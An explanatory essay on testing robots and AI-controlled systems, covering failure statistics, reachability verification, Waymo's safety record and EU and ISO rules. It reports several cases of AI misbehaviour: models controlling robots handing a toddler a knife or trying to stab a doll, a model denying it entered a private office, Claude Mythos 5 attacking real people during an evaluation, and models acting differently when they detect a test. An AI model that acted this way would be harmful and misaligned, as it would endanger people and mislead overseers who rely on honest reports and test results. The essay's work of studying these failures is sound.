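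In another run, Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But each decision took several seconds, and it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late, after the egg had charred. A simulator that paused during each decision would have hidden this failure. The team describes only a handful of these episodes and gives no failure rates, so they show what kinds of mistakes Astra can make but not how often it makes them.

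The model's own account of whether it succeeded can't safely replace a better scoring rule. In a task about hanging up mugs, Astra treated a handle overlapping a peg in its camera image as proof that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table.

### Telling misperception from bad intent

If a robot does something harmful, its owner will want to know whether it misunderstood the situation or understood it and went ahead. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both by describing each scenario in text and by having the models control a simulated robot in it. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

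The text version is a control. If a model refuses to give a toddler a knife in the text version, it can evidently identify the danger. If it then hands over the knife when controlling the robot, it may have failed to recognize the knife or the child, or it may have recognized both and carried on. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, and concluded that this made the models much less safe.

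They also found that in 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Misperception cannot excuse these denials, because the count leaves out runs in which the model had not noticed where it was. The count does combine knowledge with suspicion, and a model that only suspects it entered the office is less clearly lying when it says it did not, though an honest answer would still have mentioned the doubt.

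Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the results are not real-world rates. A hundred runs are enough to estimate the knife figure to within about nine percentage points, but only for that scenario. If a household robot did 20 tasks a day, faced a similar situation in one of every thousand tasks, and made the same mistake 30 percent of the time, it would hand a toddler a knife about once every five and a half months. The experiment measured only the 30 percent. The other two numbers are illustrative, and finding out how often such situations arise would require watching robots in homes.

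Transcripts of a robot's decisions can help separate the explanations. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested language models controlling real robots by giving them harmful requests, including requests to stab a baby doll. The researchers read the transcripts and sorted the failures into four types, ranging from failures of sensing to failures of values. The most common was a failure to recognize the object. GPT-6 Sol never identified the doll as a doll, and both Sol models described it in terms such as "a white bag-like object". In an alignment failure, the model correctly identifies the object and the requested action but does not treat the action as wrong.

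One comparison controls for perception especially well. When the researchers gave a model a written list of the objects present, it refused in text every time to stab the doll. When the same model controlled the robot, it wrote that "the doll is the non-bread target" and tried to stab it in every trial. It had recognized the doll, so better cameras would not have helped. The researchers conclude that the model's alignment did not carry over from text to robots.

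The models may have complied for reasons other than bad values. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, and 35 of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved relied on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. A model that was sure it was looking at a doll might reasonably have gone ahead. The better evidence is that the same model gave opposite answers to the same request. The burner cases show a similar pattern. The models did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the 174 runs in which they complied, although they named these dangers when asked in text. They may have failed to consider the danger while moving an arm, without misperceiving the scene or intending harm.

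*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) makes a related distinction among misaligned reasoning, misaligned action, and a mismatch between the two. Its example of misaligned action is a robot that plans correctly to pick up a bag of chips but crushes them by gripping too hard. The crushing could equally be due to a lack of skill. The paper also points out that a robot may do the right thing for the wrong reason, so a tester who reads only transcripts of failures will miss some problems.

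An owner who cannot read the transcripts could change what the robot perceives, for example by telling it which object is which. If Haiku 5.5 then stopped bringing the knife, misperception would be the likely cause; otherwise, the owner would have to look for another. The cause also affects how the robot will behave later. A robot that mistakes knives for spoons may be safe with knives that have bright red handles, but one that recognizes the knife and brings it anyway will not be.

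### Finding where success turns to failure

Robots with very different abilities can get the same average score on a fixed list of tasks. Suppose a tester has ten sockets, ranging from very loose to very tight. Robot A can insert a plug into any of them, but succeeds only half the time. Robot B always succeeds with the five loosest and never with the other five. Both score 50 percent, but someone with a loose socket at home can rely on robot B.

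A tester can find where B starts to fail by halving the remaining range of sockets with each attempt, so four attempts are always enough to locate the limit among ten sockets. The same four attempts with A would usually suggest a limit too, although A doesn't have one. The tester would have to repeat some of them to find out that the results vary by chance. PCML's search for states on which its two models disagree has a similar purpose.

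RoboColiseum goes further in this direction than a plain task list, because it deliberately changes the conditions. It varies the background and lighting, the camera position, the image quality, the wording of instructions and the robot's starting pose. 机器之心 reports these results from October 2026:

| Model | Overall score | Drop in instruction-following score with degraded images |
|---|---|---|
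| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.28 | About 20 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.99 | About 32 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.91 | About 77 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.86 | About 26 points |

Argon ran with a lower reasoning setting than the others because the higher one responded too slowly, so its scores are not strictly comparable. Sol's score for following instructions fell from 95.5 with clean images to about 18 when the testers dropped frames, blocked the lens and added noise, and no such difference in settings explains the fall. Someone who compared only the overall scores would see a gap of about five points between Sol and Opus and might choose Sol because it costs less to run, which could be a serious mistake in a home where the camera gets greasy.

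The drop shows that Sol fails somewhere between a clean image and a badly degraded one, but not how much degradation it can take. A tester could find out by adding noise in small steps and blocking the lens in separate trials. Sol might also cope with a little noise or a partly blocked lens but not with both. Five kinds of change with only four levels each make 1,024 combinations, so the choice of trials matters.

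Choosing trials well is more valuable because current models are slow. Actively choosing trials typically saved Liao and colleagues 20 to 40 of them, at about a minute each. At Astra's average of 55 minutes per RoboDojo episode, the same reduction would save 18 to 37 hours. It is uncertain whether the reduction would be as large for a language model, whose failures may depend on the wording of a request as well as the height of a table. Anwar and colleagues' rule also accounts for the effort of switching tasks, which would matter less here because fetching a different object takes only a few minutes.

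Testers could save even more by predicting failures, usually in a simulator, before they run any hardware. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* cites evidence that simulation predicts real robots' results on short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects, but not on long household chores. Astra's success with rigid objects on real robots matched its results in simulation. But an error in the simulator looks just like the robot's own behavior. A badly modeled joint can make a robot appear to succeed, and a flaw in the simulated contact can make it appear to fail. A tester who used the simulator to decide which hardware trials to skip would never discover the first kind of error, because it hides the failures that a real trial would have revealed.

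Programs that automatically judge whether a robot succeeded can be wrong. The SenseTime team cites a result that models judging success from images reached a balanced accuracy of at most 60 percent on assembly tasks with a lot of contact, where guessing would give 50. The robot's own reasoning can mislead other such programs. A search that relied on judges like these would use many of its trials to investigate failures that never happened. A person still has to check the results of tasks like inserting a plug.

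### Sharing robots and publishing failures

Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma, of the robotics company Dyna, as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck" because getting a good signal takes so long once models are doing fairly well. A tester needs about 90 trials of each robot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds 50 percent of the time and one that succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the rates are 95 and 97 percent, the tester needs about 1,500 trials of each. Few laboratories have enough robots or time for that, so several groups have begun to share the work.

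RoboArena relies on volunteers who test two policies at a time and compare them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often did not finish their share of the evaluations. The leaderboard now marks the policies that have few results, one of which was a contender for first place. Comparing policies in pairs also ranks them without measuring how well each one performs, so the better of two policies may still drop most of what it picks up.

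*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a larger project, RoboColosseum, which involves the AI company Hugging Face and is separate from the simulated RoboColiseum. It gives access to more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments, including Unitree G1 humanoids, Franka arms and small LeRobot SO-101 arms. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of evaluation. For a model as slow as Astra, which needs up to an hour per attempt, that would be enough for about three comparisons between robots that succeed 95 and 97 percent of the time. Faster policies would complete many more trials in the same time. If the hours were spread evenly, the participating models would have to share about 71 hours in each environment.

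The partners also plan to publish a record of every attempt, including the failures. O'Shei values the failures mainly as training data, because a robot that has seen only successful grasps does not learn how to recover from a slip. The failures are at least as useful for predicting what a robot will do. A laboratory that shows 17 videos of a robot placing a cup on a shelf could have made 18 attempts or 170, and a full record would show how many. A learner also needs both successes and failures to work out what separates them.

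For that purpose, the records have to include the conditions of each attempt. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers report these conditions, a statistical analysis, several measures besides the success rate, and a description of how the robot failed. A video of a gripper missing a socket does not show how tight the socket was, which camera views the model received, or whether a person had programmed the grip. With those details, another team could fit a model to the failures and choose the next socket to try.

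## From a learned model to a safety claim

A team that fitted a model to such records could predict how often a robot will miss a socket. A safety claim must also specify the harm, the place, the software version and how often the harm may happen. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a delivery robot will run into people in its corridors, and a learned model predicts the result of every test so far. The hospital could still be wrong to rely on the model, for any of these reasons.

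| Gap between the tests and the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage of conditions | Every test took place on a dry floor, but cleaners mop the corridors at night. |
| Model error | The robot needs 20 cm to stop, and the model's figure is 16 cm. |
| Unseen outcomes | The robot ignores its sensor on one approach in 500, and the testers made 70. |
| Changes after testing | An update raises the robot's top speed. |
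| Differences between test and use | The testers used a cardboard figure that stood still, but people step out of doorways. |

More tests of the same kind would help with model error and unseen outcomes, but not with the wet floor, the update or the doorways.

### Computing everything a model can reach

A learner that has a hybrid automaton of the robot can check many more situations than it could test. Reachability analysis computes every state the model can get into from a given range of starting states. *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lamrani, 2020) describes a method that moves the set of starting states forward one short time step at a time, using the law of motion for the current mode. Any part of the set that meets a guard continues under the next mode's law. If the set never touches an unsafe state, the model is safe.

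Suppose the delivery robot drives at up to 0.5 meters per second, checks its sensor ten times a second, and brakes when an obstacle is within 30 cm. In tests its braking varied between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s². In the worst case, the robot crosses the 30 cm line just after a check and travels another 5 cm before it reacts. It then needs

v² / 2a = 0.5² / (2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16 meters

to stop, which leaves a gap of about 9 cm. This one calculation covers every lower speed and every braking strength in the range, while a physical test covers a single combination. It also shows how much model error the conclusion can tolerate, since the robot would hit the obstacle only if its braking were weaker than 0.5 m/s².

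Most robots are too complicated for a formula like this, so programs for reachability analysis enclose the reachable states in a simpler shape, which may also include states the model can't reach. If the shape contains no unsafe states, the model can't reach any. If it does contain some, the model may be able to reach them, or the shape may just be too large.

### Comparing the learned model with the design

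Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta's *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces* uses reachability analysis to check whether a device in use still behaves as its manufacturer intended. The manufacturer supplies a hybrid automaton of the design and has already shown that it is safe. The researchers record the device's inputs and outputs in the field and use them to learn the modes, laws of motion, guards and resets of a second automaton. They then compute and compare the reachable states of both models.

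| States the learned model can reach | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Include all the design's states and no unsafe ones | Safe |
| Include no unsafe states, but not all the design's states | Uncertain, because the device may have changed or the learned model may be wrong or incomplete |
| Overlap the unsafe states by no more than the learning method's error | Uncertain |
| Overlap the unsafe states by more than that error | Unsafe |

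The first conclusion is too strong. On a wet floor, the delivery robot's braking falls to 0.3 m/s², so it needs 42 cm to stop and hits an obstacle 30 cm away at 0.26 m/s or more. If the designers never considered wet floors and nobody recorded the robot on one, neither automaton has a mode for them. The two sets of reachable states then match and both leave the 9 cm gap, so the unsafe robot passes.

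The comparison can reveal a mode missing from only one of the models. If the design has a wet-floor mode that the learned model lacks, Lamrani and colleagues conclude that the recordings are incomplete and that the manufacturer should supply more. If the recordings contain a mode that the design lacks, the learned model will differ from the design, and someone can investigate the difference.

The last row of the table is also too strong. The computed sets can be larger than the true ones, so an overlap with the unsafe states might come from the computation rather than the device. The researchers also measure the learned model's error as a root mean square, a kind of average. A model that is exactly right on 99 samples and off by 10 on the hundredth has a root mean square error of only 1, even though the one bad sample may come at the dangerous moment. They leave formal guarantees for the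 method to future work.

### Tests on artificial pancreases

They tested artificial pancreas systems, not robots. An artificial pancreas is a device for people with type 1 diabetes that reads blood glucose from a sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Like a walking robot, it is a hybrid system, and its errors can be fatal.

Lamrani's thesis, which covers more experiments than the paper, begins with a simulated pump with three modes that switches between them at glucose levels of 120 and 180 milligrams per deciliter. The learned model switched at 118.07 and 177.1, and its reachable states were similar to those of the true model. Lamrani defines any level above 180 as unsafe, but the pump enters its third mode only at 180 or more, so a pump that uses this mode is already at the edge of the unsafe states or inside them.

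For the paper, the researchers used glucose readings and meal records from a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic. The learned and design models again reached almost the same states. (The paper's abstract mentions "a clear safety violation", but the results section does not describe one.) Nobody had measured the patients' internal insulin levels, so a simulator supplied them. The thesis acknowledges, when describing a later experiment, that this simulator uses the same glucose equations the learner was trying to recover. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the shared equations, so it is weak evidence that they describe a real patient's body.

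The most informative experiment used data from 60 people who wore a commercial pump, the Medtronic MiniMed 670G, over three months. Lamrani first ignored the pump's design and learned six models, with two to seven modes. All six met the accuracy requirement, so accuracy alone did not determine how many modes the pump has. Lamrani chose the two-mode model because it had the smallest error.

Lamrani then compared the pump with its approved design. The learned model matched the early data but not the later data, as if the controller's settings had changed. The certification documents did not mention any such adjustment, but Lamrani found that the manufacturer's patent application describes a component that periodically retunes the controller. With this adjustment added, the model could reproduce 200 minutes of one user's data.

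This example shows how a mismatch found by the comparison can lead an investigator to ask about a component that the documents left out. The mismatch does not prove that the pump contains the component, because a patent can describe features that a product lacks, and the learner selected the size of the adjustment from a range of values to fit the data. Lamrani writes that the result needs further investigation.

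Lamrani and colleagues also suggest applying the method to MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of Boeing's 737 Max and that pilots knew too little about, but they report no such test. The method would be harder to apply to an unfamiliar robot, because it assumes noiseless recordings and a design that someone has already proved safe. Yang, Beg and colleagues write in *A Framework for Identification and Validation of Affine Hybrid Automata* that an earlier version also required good prior knowledge of the system. An owner without the design could still compare models from before and after an update, much as differential assessment does for planning agents. How often to repeat the comparison is an open question, even for the pump.

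### What 70 trials without a failure show

Suppose the hospital's testers send the delivery robot toward an obstacle 70 times and it always stops. By the formula for PCML's 25 runs, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁷⁰, where p is the true failure rate. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 4.2%

The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the robot fails on less than about 4 percent of approaches. A robot that failed on 4 percent of approaches and met ten obstacles a day would have about three collisions a week. The testers would need almost 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a thousand.

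The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and 70 approaches to the same box on the same afternoon may not be. If the robot's camera detects that box well, it will do so in all 70 trials. The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. If the testers spread 70 trials over 24 combinations of floor, lighting and obstacle, as thinly as in Pepper's runs, each combination gets about three trials. Three successes in one combination are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent in that combination.

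Testing the robot on its ordinary rounds would give the right mix of conditions but might miss rare ones. If 2 percent of approaches take place on a wet floor and the robot always fails there, there is a 24 percent chance that 70 ordinary approaches will include none on a wet floor.

### Searching for failures

The goal of capability discovery is to describe what a robot does across many conditions, including those where it works well. Black-box safety validation is narrower, because the tester defines a harm and searches for conditions that cause it, without needing a complete model of the robot. One form is falsification, which Lamrani describes as looking for a behavior that violates a safety requirement.

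The search works better when the tester measures how close the robot came to failing. For the delivery robot, the tester could record the gap between the robot and the obstacle when the robot stops. In the worst case, this gap is 9 cm on a dry floor and 4 cm on a damp floor that reduces braking to 0.6 m/s². The robot passes both tests, but the smaller gap on the damp floor gives the tester a reason to try a wetter one, which a record of only passes and failures would not.

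A failure found in this way can refute a safety claim, but, as with the robot that brought a toddler a knife, the share of failures in the tests is not the rate in ordinary use. Suppose the tester runs 50 trials on wet floors and 50 on dry ones, and the robot fails in 20 of the wet trials and none of the dry ones. It failed in 20 percent of the trials. If only 2 percent of its ordinary approaches are on wet floors, the estimated rate in use is

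0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.8%

Most of the uncertainty about this figure comes from the dry floors, where the robot makes 98 percent of its approaches. Fifty dry trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8 percent. A tester who wants to know the overall rate should therefore run more of the remaining trials on dry floors, while one who wants to find and fix failures should keep testing on wet floors.

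A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because it may have covered the wrong places. The tester can strengthen the result by planting a known fault in the robot's software and checking that the same search finds it.

### Waymo's record and its freeway restriction

Once a company has many robots in service, it can also count what goes wrong. Fleet records include conditions that no tester would have thought of, in the proportions in which they occur. The robotaxi company Waymo has analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, through June 2026. Its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than the company would expect of human drivers over the same distance. This is a reduction of 82 percent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a reduction of 95 percent.

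An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in Austin, one of the four cities studied, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. The overall rate implies only about 64 Waymo crashes across all four cities, so the rate for any one city may depend on a handful of crashes.

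Freeway construction zones were another weak point. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called these operations an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states.

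The crash figures and the restriction are compatible. Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to its count of injury crashes. That count doesn't distinguish a car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone from one that takes another route. Even a few injuries would barely have changed an average over 270 million miles. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also describes its human benchmark as one for surface streets, which would be of little use for comparing its cars with human drivers on freeways.

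Waymo had tried to fix the problem before. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. The incursions happened again after it resumed the rides. The department now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More ordinary miles would provide little proof, because few pass a closure. By the same calculation as for the delivery robot, Waymo would need 299 closures without an incursion to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in a hundred.

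The restriction does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, who also drive into work zones. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Judging that claim requires knowing how many closures its cars handled correctly, which crash reports alone don't include.

### Testing without causing the harm

A tester who looks for collisions may cause one. Testing software carries a similar risk. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026.

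The simplest precaution is to make failure harmless, for example by using a foam figure instead of a person. Testers can also limit the robot's speed and force, or have someone ready to take over. According to Potter, Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. When a specialist intervenes, the tester should treat the trial as a possible failure, or the record would make the car look safer than it is.

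A learner can also use its models to screen each test. It computes what the robot might do under every model still consistent with the results so far, and runs the test only if none of those models predicts harm. PCML's pessimistic model would be unsuitable for this because it predicts no change in untested situations, while a cautious tester has to assume that an untested situation may be harmful until there is evidence that it is not.

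Suppose the tester wants to know how the delivery robot behaves on a wet floor. To avoid a collision, the tester first has it approach the obstacle at 0.2 meters per second instead of full speed. The robot takes 7 cm to brake to a stop and never gets closer than 21 cm to the obstacle. This braking distance implies a deceleration of 0.3 m/s². At that deceleration, the robot would need 42 cm to stop from full speed and would hit the obstacle. By the same calculation, the tester can safely raise the speed in steps to just under 0.4 meters per second.

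The calculation holds only if the braking law stays the same as the speed rises. If the wheels lock above 0.35 meters per second, the robot enters a mode that the slower tests did not reveal. Raising the speed in small steps helps if the braking changes gradually, but it gives no warning of a sudden change. Careful testing also leaves the most dangerous conditions unobserved, so the tester has to study them in a simulator or with the foam figure.

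### When the system can tell that it is being tested

Anyone who relies on a test assumes that the robot will behave the same way afterward. Volkswagen broke this assumption with a "defeat device", which let its cars meet US emissions standards during regulatory testing but not on the road. The device could detect a test without advanced AI. Lamrani cites the case as a reason to learn models from devices in use.

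Large language models may notice that they are being tested, even if nobody programmed them to do so. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Noticing a test need not change what a model does, so Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity for such an effect. It found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behavior changed, or by how much.

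Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese companies' models show a similar trend, going from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A bad test result is still informative when the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model suspects a simulation. A good result is harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would also produce it.

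None of this evidence comes from robots, and it should not be applied to all of them. A floor cleaner that follows a fixed routine cannot suspect that it is being tested. A robot run by a language model might, especially in a simulator with crude graphics or in a laboratory where someone asks it to stab a doll. A tester could compare its behavior in announced tests and on similar tasks in ordinary use, but detecting a difference takes a lot of data. Suppose the robot fails none of 70 tests and four of 70 ordinary tasks. If the true failure rates were the same, all four failures would fall among the ordinary tasks about 6 percent of the time.

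### What standards and EU law require

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including hazards from foreseeable changes in a system that keeps learning, and to include their test results in the technical documentation. An independent body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. This requirement would not cover a robot that uses machine learning only to choose its chores, and stops for people by conventional means. The regulation excludes household appliances that come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so it may not apply to a home floor cleaner.

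Someone who modifies a machine's hardware or software after it is sold can take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens when the manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures.

The international standards ISO 10218, for industrial robots, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, call for checks that include inspection, measurement and practical tests. ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of a control system by how often they fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To demonstrate that with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would have to run a robot for three million hours, or about 340 years, without such a failure.

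Engineers instead calculate the rate from component reliability, the use of duplicate circuits and the share of faults the system detects. The calculation is good evidence about faults such as a broken sensor or a stuck relay. It does not cover hazards that arise when every part works, such as a delivery robot braking as designed 30 cm from a patient on a wet floor.
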